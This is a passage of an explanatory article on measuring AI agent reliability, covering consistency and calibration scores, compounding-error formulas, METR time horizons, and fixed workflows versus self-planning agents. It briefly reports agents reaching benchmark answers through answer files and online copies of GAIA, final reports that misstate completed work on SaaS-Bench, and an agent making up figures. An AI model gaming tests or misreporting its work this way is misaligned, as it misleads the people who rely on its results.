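Real agents have become somewhat more like the second agent. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were noticeably better calibrated, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved at the airline desk, but it didn't noticeably improve on GAIA, and some of the most recent models were worse than older ones. On the tracker, the agent with the highest average accuracy (80.0%) scored only 0.54 for discrimination. A manager could use its confidence to estimate how many tasks would go wrong that week, but would have little idea which ones.

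These results rely on the agent's own rating of its work. Methods that use the model's internal probabilities or a separately trained predictor might do better. The study used self-ratings because companies that access a model through a standard paid interface often have nothing else.

### Harm, and why it has a separate score

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how bad the breach is:

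safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A language model (again GPT-4o) searches the record of each run for violations, such as skipping the identity check or refunding the wrong amount. It rates each violation as low, medium or high severity, which the study converts to 0.25, 0.5 or 1. If a task has several violations, only the worst one counts.

If the refund agent sends one payment in a hundred to a stranger, and the judge rates this as high severity, the agent still scores 0.99 for safety. Averaging that with a consistency score of 0.84 would raise the overall score and hide the severe errors. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of the overall reliability score and treat it as a limit that an agent has to meet separately.

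GPT-5.5's results show how the formula can produce a high safety score despite serious violations. Its safety score at the airline desk was 0.96, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, yet it broke a rule 6.4% of the time. The paper says that most violations are low or moderate in severity. That may be true, but the average severity was 0.60, so at least a fifth of the tasks with violations must have included a high-severity one.

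Newer models did break fewer rules in general. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

### How much reliability improved

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score as the measure of predictability. Consistency is an average of the outcome, trajectory and resource measures from the previous section.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its GPT-5.5 counterpart show how performance on airline tasks changed between the two models.

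| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.97 | 0.96 |

This gain is moderate, as were the study's gains at the airline desk more generally. The study found almost no gain on GAIA. Princeton University reports that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. Its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 62.8% on GAIA, a reliability of 0.79 and a consistency of only 0.61. Gains may have been smaller on GAIA because a web search can go wrong in many more ways than the airline desk, which allows only a limited set of actions.

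Larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones, and often less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways, so its runs vary more. Part of the pattern probably also arises because weak agents fail many tasks on every run, which counts as consistency. One agent on the tracker scored 0.76 for consistency, ahead of GPT-5.5's 0.72, even though its average accuracy was only 27.6%.

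### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

The accuracy and reliability scales are not comparable, because even an agent that performs very poorly gets a high reliability score. Across the 15 agents, average accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, so on a chart the reliability line looks almost flat beside the accuracy line.

Suppose an assistant makes the same searches on every run, at the same cost, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the right answer. It always reports 50% confidence. With five runs, its outcome consistency would be about 0.2, but its trajectory and resource consistency would both be 1, for an average of 0.73. Its predictability would be 0.75. Rewording a question wouldn't change its chance of answering correctly, so its robustness would be about 1. Its overall score would be 0.83, better than nine of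 the 15 real agents. Since an assistant that answers by coin flip would score 0.83, a rise from 0.81 to 0.89 may matter more than it appears to.

The overall reliability score also depends on accuracy, although the paper describes its metrics as independent of it. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. An agent that reports its average success rate as its confidence on every task scores 0.76 at GPT-5.2's accuracy and 0.84 at GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84, about what it would have scored by reporting 79.5% confidence after every task. Nearly two-thirds of its gain in overall reliability came from predictability, so a good part of that gain may be higher accuracy counted again.

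The compressed scale makes progress look smaller than it was, while the link with accuracy makes it look larger, so the separate measures are a safer guide than the average. The evidence that reliability is lagging is strongest for discrimination on GAIA and for outcome consistency, which rose only from 0.80 to 0.83 between the two OpenAI models at the airline desk. It is weak for calibration, which clearly improved. The tests of faults and formats were too easy to show much either way, since many agents were already near the maximum.

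The evidence is also narrow. Two sets of tasks can't represent everything people ask agents to do, and there are only 26 airline tasks. GPT-5.5's 79.5% has a standard error of about 7 points, by the formula for new tasks in the previous section. Comparisons between models are somewhat more certain, because all the models were tested on the same tasks.

Each set of tasks also had only one scaffold, and the choice of scaffold can change results a great deal. On CORE-Bench, a test of scientific programming, Princeton University researchers found that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in the team's previous scaffold. Correcting the grading by hand then raised its score from 77.8% to 95.5%. The reliability study does not yet cover Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, so its results apply to models in the scaffolds it tested, and a company with a better scaffold might see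 a different pattern.

### Mistakes in the tests

The 24 discarded airline tasks show how a bad test can make a good agent look unreliable. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page on the original set lists incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. If an agent solves a task and reports 95% confidence, but the answer key is wrong, the grader records a confident failure. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the 26 clean tasks, every agent was more accurate on the clean tasks, and nearly every agent scored better on predictability and safety.

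Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve, which makes sense because a good agent fails a task every time if the answer key is wrong. Consistency scores from the original airline tasks therefore partly reflect errors in the answer key.

GAIA had the reverse problem, because agents could sometimes find the answers. The correct answer was in a file the agent could open, and in many cases agents went straight to websites that hosted copies of the test. Princeton University says the final version of the study closed both routes and blocked the common online copies. The team also added a missing piece of software, without which agents had failed every task involving a certain kind of spreadsheet.

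The team's first formula for outcome consistency was wrong too. It scored any task without a unanimous result as zero, so four successes out of five counted the same as an even split. Four readers independently spotted this error. The final results use the corrected formula and still show that reliability rose more slowly than accuracy.

### The case that capability is enough

Someone who runs an airline desk might not care much about these scores, because agents are failing less often. GPT-5.2 got about 40% of requests wrong, and GPT-5.5 got about 20% wrong. If the next few models keep halving the failure rate, failures will soon be too rare for inconsistency to matter much. On this view, a capable enough agent will be reliable, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately.

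Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent and could rightly be certain of everything. But they say current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers will keep writing harder tests as models improve. As long as agents make mistakes, two with the same accuracy can still differ as much as refund agents A and B.

The second half of this reply is weaker than the first, because a shop's refunds don't get harder when researchers write a harder test. For a fixed job, better models do remove failures, and an agent may eventually become good enough that the rest hardly matter. But at 80% accuracy with unpredictable failures, staff still have to check every refund, just as they did at 60%. Most of the savings come only once failures are rare, and how rare they must be depends on how much a failure costs.

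### Easy questions, many times over

A test with very high scores can show what happens as models approach perfection. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture without steam rising from them, and in another it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

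The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that change details such as names or layout. Every model answered each question six times. To pass a family, a model had to answer all four questions correctly on four tries each, or 16 answers in all. The researchers call this measure "family pass^4" and estimate it from the six tries with the formulas in the previous section.

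The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. Four of the 18 models show the range:

| Model | Right on one try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
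| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is arithmetic, because any imperfect model does worse when it has to be right 16 times. Every model would score very poorly if it had to be right 100 times. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their failures were concentrated on certain questions.

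GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so nearly all of its failures came from questions it missed every time. By the previous section's standards, it is extremely consistent, like refund agent A.

But agent A was useful because it failed on whole types of request, which the shop could learn to send to staff. The models in this exam mostly failed on single questions and passed the near-copies. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any failure had failures on just one of their four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three together had 11 out of 324. A tester who repeated any one of those questions would see consistent results and could easily conclude that the model was always right, or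 always wrong, about the whole type.

The exam results also give some support to the view that capability is enough. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, accuracy on a single try rose only one point, from 96.8% to 97.8%, but the share of families passed rose from 83.4% to 92.4%. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, that share rose from 49.7% to 73.7%. By this measure, reliability is improving quickly, faster than the usual accuracy score. The Princeton scores suggested the opposite partly because they divide by normal accuracy or reward consistent failure, while family pass^4 credits only correct answers.

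Letting a model reason for longer before answering also helped, though mostly on text. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of mathematical and rule-following families it passed rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. In vision, the share rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points, caused 73% of all wrong answers. Such errors matter a lot for an agent that works from a screen, but much less for one that reads an order database.

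The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, so the 85.8% reflects performance on known weak spots rather than on easy questions in general. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. A single person was right 90.8% of the time on the original questions, below the best models, and nobody asked people to answer all four versions four times each.

Kelly and colleagues gave each model one prompt and no tools because they wanted to measure the model and not the software around it. The exam ends after one reply, so it doesn't test whether an agent that misreads a number on a screen would carry the mistake into every later step or notice that the total looks wrong and go back.

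## Why does reliability fall as agents work longer without a check?

An agent that misreads an order total may quote the wrong figure to the customer, refund that amount and then enter it in the accounts. The longer the agent works before anyone checks its work, the more chances it has to make such a mistake, and the more work it may base on that mistake. Simple arithmetic partly explains why long runs fail more often than short ones, but tests of real agents show that this explanation is too pessimistic in some respects and incomplete in others.

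### A small chance of error at every step

Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, then

chance of success = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and a 37% chance of completing 100.

| Right on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
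|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | about 6,930 |

On a ten-step task, raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% only raises its overall success rate from 90% to 99%. But the agent can complete ten times as many steps before its chance of success falls to 50%. A short test can therefore hide most of the difference between two agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw a similar pattern in its own tests. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills each action needs.

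### Catching mistakes along the way

People also make mistakes in long jobs, and they often finish anyway because they notice and fix them. If an agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors, the formula becomes

chance of success = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the chance of completing a hundred steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Making a tenth as many errors and repairing none of them would have the same effect. Repairing half of the errors would raise the chance of completion to 61%.

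This assumes that repairs take no effort and are always possible. An agent can correct a wrong date, but it may not be able to get back a refund it has sent to a stranger. The agent also has to notice an error before it can fix it, and it can fail at either step.

Most business tasks in *SaaS-Bench* take more than 100 steps. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was processing an expense claim when it noticed, at step 124, that a bill was dated March 19 instead of March 20. It opened the editing form to correct this. Forty-one steps later, it marked the bill as done on its list without having checked the date again. Its final report gave the date as March 20, but the bill still had the old date. Under the recovery formula, this error counts as unrepaired, although the agent had spotted it and knew how to fix it.

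### Where the formula goes wrong

The compounding formula assumes that steps are independent and equally difficult, and that any error is fatal. Researchers often adopt these assumptions without testing them. In *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, Yang and Zhu (2026) multiply the reliabilities of successive models in a chain, stating that this assumes independent failures. They then work out how to divide a limited number of output tokens among the models.

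Their formula for feedback loops shows how much the answer depends on such assumptions. If two models must both be right in each of K rounds, with reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂, the loop's reliability is (ρ₁ρ₂)ᴷ. Two models that are each right 95% of the time would both be right in all three rounds of a three-round loop only 74% of the time. Another round of checking can only lower reliability under this formula, because no round can repair an earlier one, whereas it could raise reliability a lot under the recovery formula.

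*SaaS-Bench* offers a rough test because it grades each task at several checkpoints, such as whether a payment exists and has the right amount. It uses the compounding formula to explain why agents pass many checkpoints but finish almost no tasks. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 43.9% of the available points and fully completed 3.8% of the tasks.

The formula correctly predicts that performance falls as tasks have more checkpoints. Average scores fell from 65% on tasks with six checkpoints or fewer to 27% on tasks with 18 or more. But the formula overstates the drop. With ten checkpoints per task and a 43.9% chance of passing each, it predicts that the agent will complete about 0.03% of tasks, less than a hundredth of the actual share. As with pass^k, raising an average to a power gives too low a figure when some tasks are easier than others.

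One mistake can also cause several checkpoints to fail together. For the same average score, this leaves more of the other runs with every checkpoint passed. In another task, Opus 4.6 had to set up a company called Arcturus Digital as a customer in an accounting program, then record its invoices and payments. It also filled in the contact person's name, and the program created an individual customer, Elena Vasquez, with the company as a detail. Every later record went to the wrong customer. Fifty-two steps later, the agent opened a report showing "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected balance of $55,000 and took it as proof that its work was correct. Because of the mistake, it failed five checkpoints and lost 10 of the 33 points.

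The assumption that any error is fatal doesn't hold for every job. The refund agent that works through 500 requests overnight is doing 500 short tasks. If it gets 99% of them right, it has less than a 1% chance of a perfect night, but it will make only five wrong refunds on average. As long as the agent starts each request afresh, one mistake doesn't affect the next request. Working longer without a check hurts reliability most when later work depends on earlier work.

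### METR's time horizon

Tasks are hard to compare by their number of steps, because agents choose their own steps and one agent may need twice as many as another. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures a task by how long it takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Each agent then attempts each task six times.

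METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with success falling as human time increases. If t is the time a task takes a person, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. At t = h, the formula gives exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take two hours for a person new to the project, like a contractor in the first week. It does not mean that anyone can leave the agent alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than the person when they succeed. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, and agents do worse on messier work.

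### How long the horizons are now

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set, as well as more open-ended ones, and that results were weaker on tasks that need judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The work week is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure.

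METR needed longer tasks because the old ones were too short to measure the best models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that none of the roughly 230 tasks then in use took more than 30 hours, and names the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. By May 2026, METR was warning that any time horizon estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

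METR's time horizon estimates had become very uncertain by the time it measured Claude Opus 4.6. Its first figures, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at a 50% success rate and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in early March. Soon afterward, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact number literally.

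A model's measured time horizon can also change when the test tasks change. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for an 80% success rate (quoted in tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Five months later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger set of tasks, and GPT-5's 50% horizon rose to 3 hours 34 minutes. Of the 31 tasks in that set that would take a person eight hours or more, only five had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest.

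The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with several treatments of the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could multiply or divide a model's horizon by 2.3.

Horizons are much shorter in daily work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons at 80% with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI's work inside the companies. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a general index of AI capabilities, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Even so, a gap this large is a strong reason not to plan a company's work around a benchmark horizon.

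### Does every minute carry the same risk?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler curve in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time, which statisticians call a constant hazard. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

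A task twice as long as the 50% horizon has a 25% chance of success, and one three times as long has a 12.5% chance. If the 50% horizon is h, the success rate falls to q at a task length of h × ln(1/q) / ln 2. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than two minutes.

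For GPT-5, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, or 0.32 of the 50% horizon. METR's figure was 25 minutes, or 0.18 of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the ratio was only 0.07, using the February figures. Success falls sooner than a constant hazard implies, and then more slowly.

Differences in task difficulty can produce this shape even if each task has a constant hazard. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. Overall, the agent's success rate is 80% at 20 minutes and 50% at about 91 minutes, so the ratio of the two times is 0.22. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures. At eight hours, the agent still succeeds 25% of the time, almost entirely on easy tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, with a half-life of 91 minutes, it would succeed less than 3% of the time.

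A curve can also flatten because the risk really falls during a run, for instance if most failures come from the agent's early choices. The average curve can't distinguish these explanations, but repeated runs of the same tasks provide some evidence. If all tasks of the same length were equally difficult, GPT-5 would have roughly a 50% chance of success on every task near its 50% horizon, and it would succeed in all six runs on less than 2% of them. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

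This fits the idea that tasks of equal length vary greatly in difficulty. It also puts GPT-5 somewhere between refund agents A and B, so a company may gain more by learning which two-hour tasks GPT-5 always completes than by giving it only shorter tasks.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Difficulty rose steadily outside that range, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in success rate can change the horizon a lot,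 so its ratio of 0.18 is less exact than it looks.

The gap between the two curves widens at high success rates. METR's logistic curve, extended to 99%, gives GPT-5 a horizon of about half a minute, and Ord's gives two minutes. For Opus 4.6, the logistic curve gives nine seconds, but it is hard to believe that Opus 4.6 would be worse than GPT-5 at this level. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

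The ratios are more useful for estimating the 80% horizon. If GPT-6 Astra's work week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 13 hours by Ord's rule, or roughly three to seven hours by the ratios for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.

### How often would a person fail?

A success rate of 50% or 80% can make an agent look unreliable even when people would do no better. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a three-hour task needs to know how often a competent person fails at it, which a fixed threshold doesn't measure.

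METR's human testers also succeeded less often as tasks got longer. In the fitted curves, GPT-5 does worse than the testers only on tasks longer than about four and a half hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. On a three-hour task, both would fail more often than not. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task times, which makes some tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler accounted for those attempts, models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

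The objection is sound, but METR's human results can't yet settle the question. METR considers its testers poorly motivated to succeed, and small changes in their assumed ability have absurd effects on the results. If the horizon is defined as the longest task on which an AI system beats the testers, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 444 billion minutes, but it falls to 36 minutes if better-motivated people are assumed to succeed about twice as often on the longest tasks. A shop would learn more by having its own staff and its agent process the same sample of refunds.

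Ord noticed that people's success fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. That would give them a higher r in the recovery formula, so they could make as many mistakes as an agent and still finish more long tasks.

### Early choices that split runs apart

If long runs failed only through small, independent slips, repeated runs of the same long task would usually earn similar partial scores, because the luck would average out. On *SaaS-Bench*, they often didn't. These are the scores, out of 1, from three runs each:

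| Model and task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, staff grievance | 0.214 | 0.679 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, expense claim | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, expense claim | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The software returned to the same starting state before each run. In the first grievance run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed part of the work in the personnel system and then stalled. In the second, it finished that stage, recorded the expenses and created the follow-up tasks. It failed to set up the ticketed event but continued with the parts that didn't depend on the event. In the third, it passed no checks.

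*SaaS-Bench* traces such differences to a few decisions, often early ones: which application to open first, how to read an unclear form field, or whether to keep retrying a button that doesn't work. Each run has a step limit, so an agent that spends 50 steps on one form may have too few left for the rest of the task. Scores varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications.

The errors support this account. Failed checkpoints mostly involved a missing record, and less often one with a wrong value. In many cases, the agent had never reached the step or never tried it. The compounding formula instead assumes that the agent tries every step and occasionally gets one wrong.

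Every model also passed fewer late checkpoints than early ones, with a similar relative drop for strong and weak models. The authors see this as a structural limitation of current agents. They may be right, but late checkpoints often depend on early ones, so an agent whose skill never declined would still show some of this drop. Scores also fell from about 53% on the simplest tasks to below 20% on the longest, but task difficulty may explain part of that fall. The authors measured length by the number of steps Claude Opus 4.6 took, and an agent takes more steps when it is struggling.

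### Models misled by their own errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested whether models get worse as they work longer. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and every turn was equally hard, but accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on.

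To test whether the length of the conversation alone caused this, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then compared models at the same point in the conversation. The more errors a model's earlier answers contained, the more new errors it made. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so they tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

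An agent that has just made a repairable error is more likely to make another while trying to fix it, so its steps are not independent. This lowers reliability because the runs with the most errors to fix are also the hardest to recover. If the first error is fatal, later errors don't affect the chance of success, because the run has already failed.

Larger models were affected just as much, but letting a model reason before each answer largely removed the effect. Most leading models now reason this way by default, so this simple kind of self-conditioning is probably a much smaller problem than it was in 2025. However, the experiment used plain sums and did not give models false records like those that misled Opus 4.6 about Arcturus Digital.

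### Lost context

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a long run can exceed that limit. The scaffold may then drop old messages or replace them with a summary, and the agent continues from its notes. If the notes are wrong, the agent may have no reason to recheck its work. After saving the customer record, Opus 4.6 wrote in its memory that it had created Arcturus Digital, and it relied on that note when it created the invoices. In the expense claim, its final report repeated the date it had intended to enter.

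This weakness seems to have shrunk. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), based on early-access use totaling more than 20 billion tokens, reports that the model stays coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. That is an impression from use and not a measurement, but the same claim would have been implausible for the models of a year earlier.

Newer models also handle screens and forms better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These scores aren't comparable with Opus 4.7's 3.8% on *SaaS-Bench*, which uses different tasks. Still, an agent that needs less time per task probably wastes fewer steps on difficult forms.

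The evidence that repeated runs of the same task now end the same way is much weaker. In CoworkerBench, the best agent, which ran on the even newer Astra 6.2, had mixed results across runs on about a third of its tasks.

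## When does letting an agent choose its own steps beat a fixed workflow?

Many of the long runs in the previous section went wrong at an early choice, such as which application to open first. A designer can remove those choices by fixing the steps in advance. This works only if the designer knows the right steps, and in some jobs nobody knows them until the work is under way.

### Two ways to take the wrong route

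Suppose a programmer writes a workflow that suits 80% of a shop's refund requests, and the model carries out the steps correctly 95% of the time. The workflow gets 76% of requests right. An agent that plans for itself can attempt any request, but it chooses suitable steps only 90% of the time. If it carries them out equally well, it gets about 86% right.

The agent is clearly better on average. But if the shop runs each request five times, the workflow succeeds all five times on about 62% of requests and the agent on only 46%. The workflow's fixed steps are wrong for the same fifth of requests every time, whereas the agent can choose a wrong step on any request. This makes the workflow more like refund agent A and the self-planning agent more like B.

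An agent could at best match a workflow that suited every request. The choice therefore depends largely on how often one fixed sequence of steps suits the request and how often the agent finds a good sequence. A smaller advantage of workflows is that they can show the model only the text it needs for each step, while an agent usually plans with the full history in its context.

### Nineteen tasks with the same tools

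Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, used 19 tasks, including medical calculations, murder mysteries and airline baggage fees, to compare fixed workflows with agents that chose their own steps. They spent about six weeks writing and tuning the workflows. Each workflow was a Python program that called a set of tools. Some tools were ordinary code, and others made a separate call to a language model that saw only the inputs for that step.

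The agents had the same tools but chose which to call next after reading each result. Both designs ran on the model DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers also tried a single model call with no tools.

| | Average accuracy | Cost per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 64% | $0.70 |
| Self-planning agent | 56% | $1.66 |
| One model call, no tools | 47% | $0.44 |

The workflow won on 12 of the 19 tasks. That count alone is weak evidence, because a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 19 tosses about 18% of the time. But the workflow won by as much as 43 points and never lost by more than 9. Two tasks, financial questions and income tax, account for over half of the difference in the averages. Without them, the workflow's lead would be about 4 points.

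Comparing those two tasks with τ-bench's retail desk helps explain the result. In the table's third design, the model wrote a complete plan for each case before calling any tools.

| Task | Fixed workflow | Self-planning agent | Whole plan written first | One call, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions (FinQA) | 75% | 32% | 18% | 62% |
| Income tax (RuleArena) | 50% | 15% | 43% | 11% |
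| Retail desk (τ-bench) | 52% | 56% | 15% | 11% |

FinQA questions require calculations based on a company's financial tables and the surrounding text. The steps hardly change between questions: find the figures, choose the calculation and carry it out. A fixed workflow therefore suits nearly all of them.

That explains why the agent couldn't do much better than the workflow, but not why it did far worse than the same model with no tools. Kumar and colleagues report that the agents' tool calls often failed because of errors in syntax or meaning, so much of the agent's trouble with FinQA probably came from clumsy tool use rather than bad planning. On eight of the tasks, giving the agent different tools, which a model had derived from recorded runs, raised its average from 44% to 54%, about level with the handwritten workflow's 55%. However, the agent with these tools cost $11.17 per 100 cases,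 compared with $0.49 for the workflow.

At the retail desk, a plan written before the conversation can't account for answers the customer hasn't given yet, which fits its score of only 15%. The fixed workflow did much better because it had several routes and used a model call to choose among them. The agent beat the workflow by about two of the 54 test cases, so it is fair to conclude that letting the agent plan its own steps did no harm there.

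A single model call with no tools beat both the agent and the fixed workflow on three tasks. On one of them, answering questions about a small table of penguins, the single call scored 93%, compared with 72% for the agent and 63% for the workflow. Splitting an easy question into steps gave the model more chances to make a mistake.

### Was the comparison fair?

The workflows had an advantage because people tuned them on practice cases, while each agent got a default prompt built from descriptions of the task and its tools. The researchers intended this, so that the agents would lack the information contained in the workflows. That is a reasonable way to measure what a written procedure adds, but it doesn't show that code has to enforce the procedure.

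The study gives some reason to doubt that it does. Carefully written prompts that gave the model time to think but no tools averaged 56%, the same as the agents. Without the instructions that suggested steps to follow, the prompts' average fell to 50%. An agent with the workflow's steps written into its prompt might have closed some of the gap, but the study didn't include one.

The study also tested only one model, which newer models have long since surpassed, and most of its tasks had steps that a person could work out in advance. It compared average accuracy, so it can't show which design succeeds more consistently when the same case is repeated.

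A smaller experiment tested the effect of giving an agent better instructions while leaving it free to act. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) ran a GPT-4o agent in a simulated office with a client database, a file store, a chat program and an issue tracker. Each of the 12 tasks had a brief and a detailed version. In the brief version of one task, the agent had to find discrepancies in a trust's beneficiaries and produce a spreadsheet. The detailed version listed five steps, added a column for the difference between the two records and specified where to upload the file.

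| Instructions | Checkpoints passed | Tasks completed | Steps per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 24 of 49 (49%) | 2 of 12 | 10.8 | $0.137 |
| Detailed | 34 of 49 (69%) | 4 of 12 | 12.3 | $0.124 |

Nearly all the improvement came from tasks that involved finding files and calculating something from them, where the pass rate rose from about 57% to 82%. The rate stayed at just over a third on the three tasks that relied heavily on sending messages, booking meetings or updating tickets. On those tasks, the agent often identified the right action but couldn't get the relevant program to carry it out.

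Milsom treats the detailed instructions as lower autonomy, but they also told the agent where to find local copies of the files. With the brief instructions, the agent often failed to open the right files and sometimes made up figures instead. A third version that gave the locations but left the method open would have separated the effect of the extra information from the effect of lower autonomy. Until someone tests that, the result is better evidence for telling agents where files are than for restricting them.

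### Changing the plan partway through

A workflow can be fixed at some points and open to change at others. *ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a model write a program for each task, then let a reviewer interrupt the program while it ran. The reviewer was the same model, in either a fast mode or a slower reasoning mode. The study compared three levels of permission for the reviewer. The first kept the program running. The second also let the reviewer change the data in the next tool call, such as a file path. The third also let it replace the rest of the program.

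On 20 file-handling tasks, the number completed was:

| Reviewer | Keep the program | Also edit the next call | Also replace the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, three trials | 13 | 13–14 | 15–16 |
| Fast, four trials | 13 | 11–13 | 10–13 |

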